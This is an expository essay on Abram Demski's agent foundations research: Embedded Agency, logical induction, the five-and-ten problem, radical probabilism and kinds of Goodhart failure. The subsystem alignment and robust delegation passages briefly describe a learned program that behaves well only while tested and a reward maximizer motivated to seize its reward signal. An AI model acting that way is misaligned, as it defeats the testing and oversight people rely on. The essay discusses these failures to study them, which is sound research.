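# Abram Demski's work on logical uncertainty, embedded agency and radical probabilism

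## Demski's career and the problems set out in Embedded Agency

Abram Demski studies how an agent, human or machine, should form beliefs and choose actions. Standard theories of rational choice describe a reasoner that is separate from the world, knows every consequence of its beliefs and never has to think about itself. Demski examines which parts of those theories still hold when the reasoner is part of the physical world it models, cannot finish every computation, and must decide whether to rely on other reasoners, including its future self. Researchers call this field agent foundations. For years it was centered at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

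Demski came to the field through independent work on reasoning about unproved mathematics and through MIRIx workshops, small research meetings that MIRI sponsored. MIRI later made him a research fellow. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant, a colleague on the same team, sets out most fully the problems he worked on there.

The fellowship ended in the summer of 2024. In a strategy update that year, MIRI (2024) said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. The June newsletter from MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in the time available. The leadership considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's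 legal umbrella but decided against it. In August, Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that he had been unemployed for a little over a month and had no grant yet. He planned to continue the same research, chiefly on when one intelligence can trust another, and to do it more openly. Secret work at MIRI had left him feeling burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research. Grants supported him as an independent researcher in 2025, and he later took a post at AFFINE, an organisation in the same field.

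### Beliefs, bets and uncomputed facts

The standard account of belief gives every claim a probability and prescribes one way to learn. On observing *e*, the agent replaces its probability for a hypothesis *h* with the probability it earlier gave *h* on the condition that *e* is true:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and an agent gives each possibility probability 1/2. Heads then has probability 3/4. If heads comes up, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. This Bayesian update treats the observation as certain from then on and only moves probability among hypotheses the agent had at the start.

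The usual defence of these rules is a betting argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, has spent $1.20 to collect $1. An agent whose probabilities add up properly can't be exploited this way. A similar argument supports the Bayesian update, since an agent that plans to revise its beliefs in some other way can accept bets on Monday and Tuesday that together guarantee a loss.

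All of this assumes an agent that knows everything its beliefs imply. The definition of pi determines whether its millionth decimal digit is a 7, so an ideal Bayesian must give that claim probability 0 or 1. A person who has not done the calculation would do better to say 1/10. That person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. Strictly speaking, assigning 1/10 also leaves the person open to a Dutch book. Suppose they will buy or sell a ticket for 10 cents, and the ticket pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bettor who has done the calculation knows which side to take, and the person's loss was certain from the beginning because the digit could not have been different.

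More effort will not remove the problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with everything that follows from a rich enough mathematical theory. This is a counterpart, for probabilities, of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If one starts with inconsistent probabilities and performs a Bayesian update on each new theorem, the beliefs swing back and forth instead of approaching sensible estimates, because the starting beliefs contain no correct hypothesis for the updates to settle on.

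In 2016 Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed logical induction, a method that treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its current price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. The method sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a bounded amount. A trader that has worked out one digit of pi may still win a little money. But if the market kept pricing shares in a digit being 7 at 20 cents, and the digits follow no pattern that a fast program can detect, a simple program could make unlimited profit by selling those shares for digit after digit. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents. Logical induction thus replaces the old standard of immunity to every Dutch book with immunity to bets that somebody could find in reasonable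 time.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* first appeared in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts, then as a paper in 2019. In 2020, MIRI announced a major expansion covering topics including self-reference, logical uncertainty and rare catastrophes.

Embedded Agency has two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, formalizes Alexei's position. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each program that might be generating its observations, halving the weight for every added bit of length, and takes the action with the highest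 expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't be one of the things it reasons about.

Emmy plays real life and has no controller, because her choice of action is one more fact about the world. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can study and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant use these complications to divide the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, but they warn that the four are aspects of a single problem.

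Decision theory normally looks for the action that maximizes some function from actions to outcomes. Emmy, unlike Alexei, has no such function. Her world may also contain copies of her, or people who can predict her, in which case it matters how she would have responded to things she never sees. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars in every case, and Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob will state *p* = 1/2 and she will lose 25 cents every time. An agent following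 Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have committed to before receiving its observations, would choose the cheaper policy. However, UDT requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that might arise, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

That limit is the subject of embedded world-models. Bayesian theory usually assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. One guarantee holds even if every hypothesis is false, but it covers only prediction. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, an agent that starts by giving some hypothesis a weight of 1/8 can never fall more than 3 bits behind that hypothesis, however long the sequence, because its own probability for the whole sequence is at least an eighth of the hypothesis's.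 Without realizability, the agent's beliefs can still oscillate forever, its estimate of an average can be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, all assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI is separate from the fact that nobody could run it. They object that it defines rationality using an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about, which leaves out Emmy's situation.

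Self-reference makes the problem harder, because a model inside the world can change the world. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road will see a map of it and deliberately build something different, even a clever mapmaker can't draw an accurate map.

An agent with these limits will want help from something more capable, whether a tool, a successor or itself after years of learning. Robust delegation is the problem of getting that help safely. The earlier agent decides what to build, but the later one is smarter, so the earlier agent has to trust it without being able to predict it. UDT makes this harder because the earlier, less capable self has to choose a whole policy instead of a single action. With two actions and ten possible observations, it has to compare 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies. The goal is also hard to specify. An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a motive to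 seize the button that sends it, and any imperfect description of what the first agent wants is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes it.

Subsystem alignment applies the same worry to the agent's own parts. A house-building system might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. A broad search for good solutions might also find a program that has goals of its own and behaves well only while someone is testing it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a person who needs a program that prints only 1s but cannot read code, and so can only run candidates and watch. Among programs of length *L* that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of *L*. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because their number grows only exponentially,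 and dividing by it still leaves a quantity that outgrows every computable function. The argument is sound for arbitrary programs and a tester who cannot look inside them, but it does not estimate how often an actual training process would produce such a program.

### The five-and-ten problem

The clearest counterexample in *Embedded Agency* involves an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table.

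The problem arises when the agent knows what it will do. A common way to evaluate an action is to compute the expected result conditional on taking it. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $5, that condition has probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability becomes 0/0. An agent that reasons by logical proof avoids this division but has a stranger problem.

Demski and Garrabrant define two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect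 the search to fail because $10 is plainly better.

The proof depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
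2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
4. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. The reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable outright. The agent's search reaches a proof, and it takes the $5.

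The agent has made no logical error, and everything it proved is true. But the statement that taking the $10 yields nothing is true only because the agent never takes it. If it did, it would receive $10 and the statement would be false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can't correct the problem through further thought or experience, because it never makes the choice that would show what taking the $10 yields.

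Obvious repairs have their own problems. The agent above has an asymmetry, because it takes the $5 on finding a proof and the $10 by default. It could instead search short proofs first and act on the first one it finds about what its actions yield. This works in this simple universe, and the agent takes the $10. But if someone replaces the universe with a program that provably behaves the same way and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is again spurious.

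Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour. This removes the division by zero, but the agent may still reason badly about actions it rarely takes. If it nearly always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will judge turning right by how a damaged machine would fare. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, works better because it supplies real evidence, but that evidence can still mislead. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is a superb judge of character. A single random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled disposition to steal. Random trials therefore provide little evidence about the consequences of being disposed to act in a given way.

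This counterexample refutes the claim that an agent will choose well if it acts on what it can prove about the results of its own actions. Choosing requires some notion of what *would* happen, and logical implication does not provide one. People looking at the table do not have this difficulty because they are outside the problem. They can imagine putting a different agent in front of the two bills, so they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of what solving the problem requires.

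The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own code perfectly, searches proofs for as long as it needs, and follows a rule that nobody would use in a product, so the example is not a forecast of how AI systems will fail. Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that they do not expect future machines to have trouble inferring their own actions, or future AI to run on formal logic. Their practical claim is that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts of agency will be in a bad position, and that the confusion is unlikely to clear up by itself as capabilities improve. The five-and-ten problem supports that claim only indirectly, because they present the puzzles mainly as matters of curiosity and leave out the longer argument for their practical importance.

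### Whether rationality has a precise theory

Better concepts of agency may not exist in any exact form. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the name "realism about rationality" for an outlook he distrusted. Physicists can write an equation for momentum and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is essential to biology, but there is no simple formula for a given organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness than like momentum, which was largely why he doubted agent foundations.

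*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reprints a comment in which Demski replied: "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on the subject because he was still confused about it even after granting this, and AI safety looked fairly hopeless to him while he remained confused. When he later returned to the dispute, he said that he thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but denied that the difference mattered much. Fitness is a messy concept, but biologists without a theory of evolution would still have good reason to want one.

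Ngo then narrowed his objection. He suggested that "perfect rationality" may be like "perfect fitness", an idea that stops making sense at the limit. If so, researchers would learn more from how actual minds work. Demski agreed in part, but thought that Ngo had misread logical induction, which is meant to adapt an ideal to agents with finite computing power. He admitted that it still needs a massive amount of computation. Ngo has since come to hold a view very close to the one he had criticised.

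Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a sharper objection. He argued that engineers can stack many layers of design on top of logic gates because gates almost never behave unexpectedly. An imprecise theory supports conclusions only about one layer up, as the theory of evolution supports the advice not to overuse antibiotics. Beyond that, the errors accumulate. Shah expected MIRI's theories to stay imprecise and placed real AI systems at least two layers above them. Demski had argued that safety, like computer security, doesn't require precise prediction, but does require an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions must be about the system somebody actually builds, where an imprecise theory is least useful. This is a strong reply, and a counterexample like the five-and-ten problem doesn't answer it.

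How much the doubt matters depends on what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases for this research. The most modest is that it has some incidental value for safety. The "deconfusion" case is that aligning advanced AI requires a clearer understanding of agency, even if no exact theory ever emerges. The "precise specification" case requires a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that its makers understand. The "prediction" case requires one that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, including opaque neural networks. The distinction between building and predicting comes from Demski. Rice and Manheim report that in 2020 he expected researchers to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point, though he did not necessarily claim to be working towards that.

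Ngo's original doubt weighs against precise specification and prediction. So does the view of Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that the details of good reasoning are probably messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected instead that AIXI is already a precise theory and does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. These objections do not apply to deconfusion, because it does not require an exact theory, and Demski relies mostly on it in his replies to Ngo. But work on machine learning or human psychology may also make researchers less confused, and perhaps sooner. MIRI's leaders said they turned to other priorities in 2024 because of a lack of time, not an error in the research.

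The lack of experiments has drawn criticism more recently. Alex Altair, who works in the field, finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" (*Agent foundations*, 2025), partly because the powerful agents in question do not exist yet. An anonymous reader objected that humans and present-day AI models are both agents to some degree, that the models are cheap to test, and that a theory that explains nothing about either gives no reason to trust it about stronger systems. Another reader answered that Turing machines and information theory began as pure thought. The objection is weak against the five-and-ten problem, for which a proof is sufficient evidence. It is stronger against a positive theory of how agents should reason, since such a theory can be consistent and still describe nothing that anyone will build.

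## Proofs and betting arguments about how beliefs should change

Demski's positive work on reasoning began with the question of what probability to give a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Random theories and misleading proofs

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a random process that builds a mathematical theory one sentence at a time. The process draws sentences from a simple grammar, throws away any that contradict those already accepted, and never stops. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. Provable sentences never contradict a consistent theory, so they all get probability 1. No program can compute these probabilities exactly, but a program can approximate them ever more closely by generating many random theories and searching each one longer for contradictions. Demski noted as a weakness that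 the reasoner's probability for a general law need not approach 1, however many instances of the law it sees.

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner that learns mathematics by Bayesian updates. It proves that a "troll" who reveals only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can push the reasoner's belief in an open statement up and down as far as they like. The simplest version of the proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are computable and that it gives every theorem a nonzero probability. Let *x* be the open statement. No program can separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, so there is a theorem *t* that the reasoner thinks at most 50% likely if *x* is true. The troll proves "*x* implies *t*". This rules out the cases where *x* is true and *t* is false, which made up at least half of *x*'s probability, and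 leaves the cases where *x* is false untouched. The odds on *x* therefore fall by at least half. If the probability of *x* starts at 1/2, repeating this lowers it to at most 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and applying the same method to "not *x*" raises it again. If *x* is undecidable, this can go on forever. Demski worried less about hostile teachers than about reasoners who mislead themselves by finding proofs in an unlucky order.

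Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, found a way to make beliefs converge whatever the order of proofs, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Eisenstat kept the random process of 2012, but checked only for contradictions in the "and", "or" and "not" structure of sentences. He also treated the sequence as the order in which truths are revealed, so the reasoner updates on "the next sentence revealed was *S*", not just on *S*. Any unsettled sentence might come next, so its probability can never fall below its chance of being drawn, and this makes beliefs converge. The limitations emerged in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version. Only finitely many sentences can have a chance above, say, one in a thousand, and a troll can still move belief in all the others across almost the whole range. The reasoner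 also never learns that somebody is selecting what it sees.

### The assumptions behind the Bayesian update

Eisenstat kept the Bayesian update and changed what the reasoner updates on. Logical induction instead abandons the update as the general rule for changing beliefs. Demski made the case for that step in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), using the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, who had begun to develop it in the 1950s without any apparent interest in limits on computation. Jeffrey called the opposing view dogmatic probabilism, and Demski breaks it into five assumptions:

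1. **Dynamic belief.** An agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. **Static rationality.** At any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. **Empiricism.** Only observations give it reason to change them.
4. **Dogmatism of perception.** Once it has observed something, it gives that observation probability 1.
5. **Rigidity.** Observing *A* does not change any probability conditional on *A*.

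The assumptions other than empiricism imply that an agent that observes *A* must make a Bayesian update on *A*. Empiricism adds that beliefs may change only in this way. Radical probabilism keeps the first two assumptions and replaces the other three with the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. A single update can then change the agent's beliefs in almost any way, but it can't raise a claim's probability from zero. Logical induction also loosens static rationality, since its prices obey the laws of probability only approximately at any given time.

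This looks inconsistent, because the standard argument for Bayesian updates is itself a Dutch book argument. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives snow overnight a 50% chance, and gives the local school a 60% chance of closing if it snows. If it does snow, the agent plans to lower that 60% to 50%. A bookie who knows the plan sells the agent two tickets. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the school closes, with a refund if there is no snow. The second costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if it snows. If it doesn't snow, the agent gets its 60 cents back but loses the 5 cents it paid for the second ticket. If it snows, the agent collects 10 cents and sells the school ticket back for 50 cents, which it now considers a fair price, for the same total loss of 5 cents.

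The scheme works only if the bookie knows on Monday which way the agent will move from 60%. Had the agent moved up to 70%, buying back the school ticket would have cost the bookie 70 cents, and the agent would have finished 15 cents ahead. In a Dutch book argument, the bookie is normally not allowed to know more than the agent, because losing to a better-informed bettor does not show irrationality. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to an agent that knows how it will update. An agent that does not know may end up at any probability after the snow, provided it expects to be at 60% on average. He states this condition without proving it and warns that it may need further conditions.

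Demski argues that this freedom is useful even to a machine that follows a program, because the machine can't always predict its own updates. An agent often can't know what a computation will return until it has run it. For instance, a person who has never seen a convincing proof that P = NP may have no idea how they would react to one. Logical uncertainty thus gives agents a reason to change their beliefs without observing anything and in ways they could not have planned. Demski says he can't imagine being very interested in Jeffrey's view without this motive. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, offers a different motive. When an agent learns that something is true, it may also change its mind about what makes that thing true, and a rigid update can't reflect this.

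### Uncertain evidence

Jeffrey's best-known rule is more modest. It keeps rigidity and gives up only the certainty of observations. Someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being able to name anything they are now certain of. If the probability of *A* moves to *c*, a Jeffrey update sets the probability of any other claim *B* to

P_new(*B*) = *c* × P_old(*B* | *A*) + (1 − *c*) × P_old(*B* | not *A*)

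This mixes the Bayesian update on *A* with the Bayesian update on its negation. When *c* is 1, only the ordinary Bayesian update on *A* remains. Jeffrey did not think the rule was compulsory. Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006) shows that a betting argument supports the rule only if the agent has learned about *A* and nothing else.

The result also depends on the order of the updates. In Demski's example, two correlated claims *A* and *B* each start at 50%, and the agent raises its probability for *B* first and then for *A*.

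| | Both true | Only *B* | Only *A* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| *B* raised to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| Then a Jeffrey update of *A* to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Or, instead, virtual evidence of 3:2 for *A* | 43% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Raising *B* has already raised *A* to 52%, so setting *A* to 60% takes a smaller update than *B* received. *B* ends at 61.5% and *A* at 60%, whereas updating *A* first would leave *A* at 61.5% and *B* at 60%.

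Virtual evidence specifies how strongly to update a belief, rather than what its new probability must be. The agent multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio without naming an event that produced it. Moving *B* from 50% to 60% takes a ratio of 3:2. Applying the same ratio to *A* as well gives the last row of the table, whichever update comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

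Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic networks, recommended this method for combining reports from different sources. Suppose a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly over an alien origin for an artefact by 4:1, and an anthropologist's evidence favours an alien origin by 2:1. Someone who starts with odds of 3:1 on an earthly origin can combine these reports without understanding either expert's methods, and should end at 6:1 if the reports are independent of each other and of what that person already knew.

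A reader who described himself as a working Bayesian objected that none of this requires giving up Bayesian updates. If a neighbour phones to report a burglar alarm, an agent may be unsure whether the alarm rang but still be certain that the neighbour called. It can update on the call, allow for the neighbour's unreliability, and reach the same answer as Pearl. An AI system could likewise treat the arrival of a message from its camera as its observation. Demski imagines Jeffrey replying that a signal can't be cleanly separated from the observation of it, because every stage of perception is noisy. But the reader pointed out that the machinery that does the updating must have a boundary somewhere, and Demski agreed that Jeffrey had not shown how to do without one.

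Demski has a better answer for mathematical reasoning. Logical induction finds its new prices by searching for prices at which its traders' buying and selling balance, and there may be several such sets of prices. Until the calculation ends, there is no event whose likelihoods the agent could look up. One can describe the change afterwards as an update on virtual evidence, but the likelihood ratio is then derived from the new prices, so it could not have helped to find them. The reader accepted this for logical induction but stood by his criticism of the other examples. That division seems right. Thinking longer about a mathematical question may well show that an agent needs more than Bayesian updates, but the phone call and camera examples do not. Demski said that he meant the everyday examples only as illustrations, and was surprised that they had convinced any philosophers.

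### Trusting one's later beliefs

An agent that can't predict its updates can still have expectations about them. If P_n is its belief on day *n* and *m* is a later day, Demski requires that

P_n(*X*) = E_n[P_m(*X*)]

where E_n is the expected value by the agent's present beliefs. In words, today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs the agent thinks it may hold later. Suppose an agent gives *X* 70% today but expects to give it 60% next month. A bookie sells it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if *X* is true. He also buys from it, for 60 cents, a certificate that will pay whatever the agent thinks the ticket is worth next month. When the time comes, the certificate pays exactly enough to buy the ticket back, and the bookie keeps 10 cents. He needs to know only what the agent expects now, so the objection to the snow bets does not apply. The argument does assume that the agent has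 beliefs about its own future beliefs.

The rule follows from a stronger condition, which Demski calls strong self-trust:

P_n(*X* | P_m(*X*) = *y*) = *y*

An agent that learned it would later give *X* a probability of 80%, and learned nothing else, should give it 80% now. Skyrms proves this by comparing two tickets. The first pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for *X* is *y*, and the second pays $1 if, in addition, *X* is true. Tomorrow, either both tickets will be worthless or the first will be worth $1 and the second $*y*, so the second ticket's price today must be *y* times the price of the first. The proof assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to tomorrow's probability being *y*, and that the truth about everything is eventually revealed.

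Even so, strong self-trust is too strict a condition for an agent that can reason about sentences that refer to its own beliefs. For example, a sentence might state that the agent will give that very sentence a probability below 50% tomorrow. If the agent learned that tomorrow's probability would be 60%, it would know the sentence was false and should give it 0%, not the 60% that strong self-trust requires. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) argues against the exact condition and replaces it with a slightly weaker one. Demski accepts that argument.

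Philosophers know strong self-trust as the Reflection Principle, and many reject it for a different reason, which is that people sometimes have good grounds to distrust their future beliefs. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a paper on bets made over time, the principle is supported by a Dutch book argument but faces numerous compelling counterexamples. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers are therefore suspicious of all Dutch book arguments that rely on bets made over time. If they are right, Demski's argument is also in doubt, because he uses such bets to justify the constraints that remain once Bayesian updating is no longer required.

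Demski responds by limiting what an agent must trust. A radical probabilist trusts the results of a "virtuous epistemic process", such as thinking carefully for longer. A psychedelic pill interrupts that process, so the agent would not endorse whatever beliefs the pill produced. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski admitted that it didn't and called it his own sensible interpretation of them. Another critic observed that the formalism assumes a trusted process without explaining which physical events belong to it.

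Logical induction fills part of this gap by specifying a procedure that comes to trust its own later prices. These are the prices the procedure defines mathematically, which could differ from the output of a damaged computer running it. The critic replied that the procedure does not know that it is the thing it trusts. Demski agreed that this was a real philosophical problem but did not think it had to delay the research.

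### Convergence and calibration

Demski also argues that a rational agent can't keep changing its mind forever. If its probability for some claim falls below 40% and rises above 60% infinitely often, a trader can repeatedly buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it for 60 cents, making 20 cents each time. Bayesian updating can fail to prevent these swings when all the agent's hypotheses are false. For example, an agent might watch flips of a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. If the agent starts by giving each a probability of 1/2, it will keep switching between favoring one and favoring the other.

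Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads and tails are level, the agent is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. With a fair coin the counts draw level infinitely often, so these jumps of 1/6 never stop, and neither do much larger swings. A lead of ten heads makes the agent about 99.9% sure of the 2/3 hypothesis, and a lead of ten tails makes it equally sure of the other. It would predict better if it stayed at 1/2, but because it updates by Bayes' rule, it gives the thousandth reversal as much weight as the first.

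The obvious fix is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but Demski replies with a coin that gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads and so on, which defeats a prior designed for independent tosses. A defender could add that pattern too, and Demski is not sure who would win in the end. A reader asked whether the trouble depends on two hypotheses being exactly equally wrong. It does for the coin, because if the true chance of heads were 0.500001, the agent would eventually settle on the false belief that the chance is 2/3, though perhaps only after hundreds of billions of tosses. Demski answered that his main concern was an adversary, as in the trolling theorem, and that in mathematics even an ordinary stream of proofs keeps moving a Bayesian's beliefs by amounts too large to ignore.

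His argument for calibration has the same form. If events that an agent calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time, a bookie can bet on them at odds of 85:15 and profit in the long run. The agent should notice the pattern and raise its estimates, even without a hypothesis to explain it. Bayesian updates do not guarantee calibration, although Demski acknowledged that a particular prior might be well calibrated.

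Neither bookie is sure to profit, since one may be left holding a worthless ticket after the last swing and the other may have a run of bad luck. A traditional Dutch book requires a certain gain, but these strategies still count under logical induction, which rules out unlimited profit at bounded risk. A critic therefore objected that the argument depended on logical induction, not on radical probabilism in general. He also asked how a generalization of Bayesianism could offer guarantees that Bayesianism lacks. Demski conceded the inconsistency and called radical probabilism "mostly a generalization".

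For convergence, Demski also cited Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002), though he said he had not tried to understand the details of its proofs. Skyrms describes the result as a version of "coherence entails convergence" that needs weaker assumptions about probability. Under this kind of theorem, a coherent agent must be certain that its own beliefs will converge. The Bayesian with the coin meets that requirement because it gives probability zero to the long-run balance of heads and tails that would keep its beliefs changing. Zabell's theorem therefore can't show that radical probabilists do better than Bayesians in a world that they have ruled out. Logical induction gives a stronger guarantee, because it protects the agent against a specified class of traders whatever the world is like.

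The critic further objected that deciding which bets are fair requires first deciding what the agent could have known, which seems to be most of the problem. Demski answered that the betting criterion for logical induction came first, and the algorithm that satisfied it followed soon afterwards. The criterion also explains why the algorithm has so many good properties at once. He called radical probabilism a "gateway drug", meaning that it gives people a reason to learn logical induction and is easier to explain.

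### Evidence as another trader

Radical probabilism leaves open where updates come from. In February 2025 Demski addressed this by questioning the distinction between predictions, which an agent supplies, and evidence, which the world supplies. In a betting market, a judge settles each claim at $1 or $0. Demski pointed out that a trader with unlimited money who buys every true claim for $1 could replace the judge. Treating the judge as a trader also allows for weaker judges, such as one who buys a claim whenever its price falls below 3 cents and sells whenever it rises above 5 cents. This judge would influence the price without settling the claim.

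Demski uses the word "judgement" for anything that can act as both prediction and evidence. For example, a price predicts later prices and is also evidence about whether earlier ones were right. A philosophical intuition is also a judgement. It counts for or against a theory, but it is too fallible to treat as a certain observation, and other intuitions may overturn it. Demski thinks AI training needs to allow for fallible evidence. Developers can train language models well on mathematics, where feedback is reliable, but on less clear-cut questions the feedback may be no more reliable than the reasoning it is supposed to correct.

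The proposal widens what can count as feedback but leaves open which judgements deserve influence. A trader with unlimited money could distort every price in the market. Demski argued that such a trader is safe if it buys only proved claims, because it never reverses its bets and so only moves money from those who bet against it to those who bet with it. He suggested that one that keeps a claim's price above a fixed minimum should also be safe, unless the claim is proved false. He left the general question of which traders are safe as an open problem.

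## Examples and informal models: Goodhart's law, partial agency and myopia

Demski's work on optimization is less well supported than his work on belief. It consists mostly of small examples and loosely stated models, which he published in 2019 and revised in public when readers found faults.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law covers several failures that call for different remedies. Garrabrant sorted them into four kinds, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Demski and Garrabrant used the same four in their account of robust delegation.

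Suppose a gardener wants tomatoes and judges her plants by their height. Regressional Goodhart occurs when she picks the tallest plant, which probably owes some of its height to luck and so will tend to fruit less well than its height suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when she feeds a plant until it is twice the normal height. Taller plants bore more fruit within the ordinary range, but this one may grow only leaves. Causal Goodhart occurs when she grows plants in dim light, which stretches their stems. Good soil had caused both height and fruit, so stretching the stems adds no fruit. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when she pays a nursery by the height of its seedlings, which gives the nursery a reason to sell her a tall variety that barely fruits.

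The regressional case has an exact solution under simple assumptions. Let an option's score be its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E[value | score = *s*] = *s* × 1 / (1 + 1) = *s* / 2

An option that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 is expected error. Someone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed but will still have chosen the best option, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. An option that scores 2 on a test with an error variance of only 1/4 has an expected value of 2 × 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 1.6, so it is a better choice than the option that scored 3.

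### Whether uncertainty solves the problem

Demski once wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had proposed that an AI system should keep a probability distribution over what people might want instead of committing to one guess.

Halving the scores works only because the example specifies the two variances. If an agent starts with the wrong variances, its corrected estimates can stay too high however many cases it sees, since Bayesian updates do not guarantee calibration. Demski therefore asks for calibration directly. In the comments on the post, he imagines an agent that nearly always overrates the options it scores above 0.99, whose true values average 0.5. A calibrated learner would lower its ratings of all those options, and might then prefer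 ones it rates at 0.989. Calibration can be enough against regressional Goodhart, where the same error recurs and the agent has many past cases to learn from, but not against extremal Goodhart, because the agent has seen few or no extreme cases.

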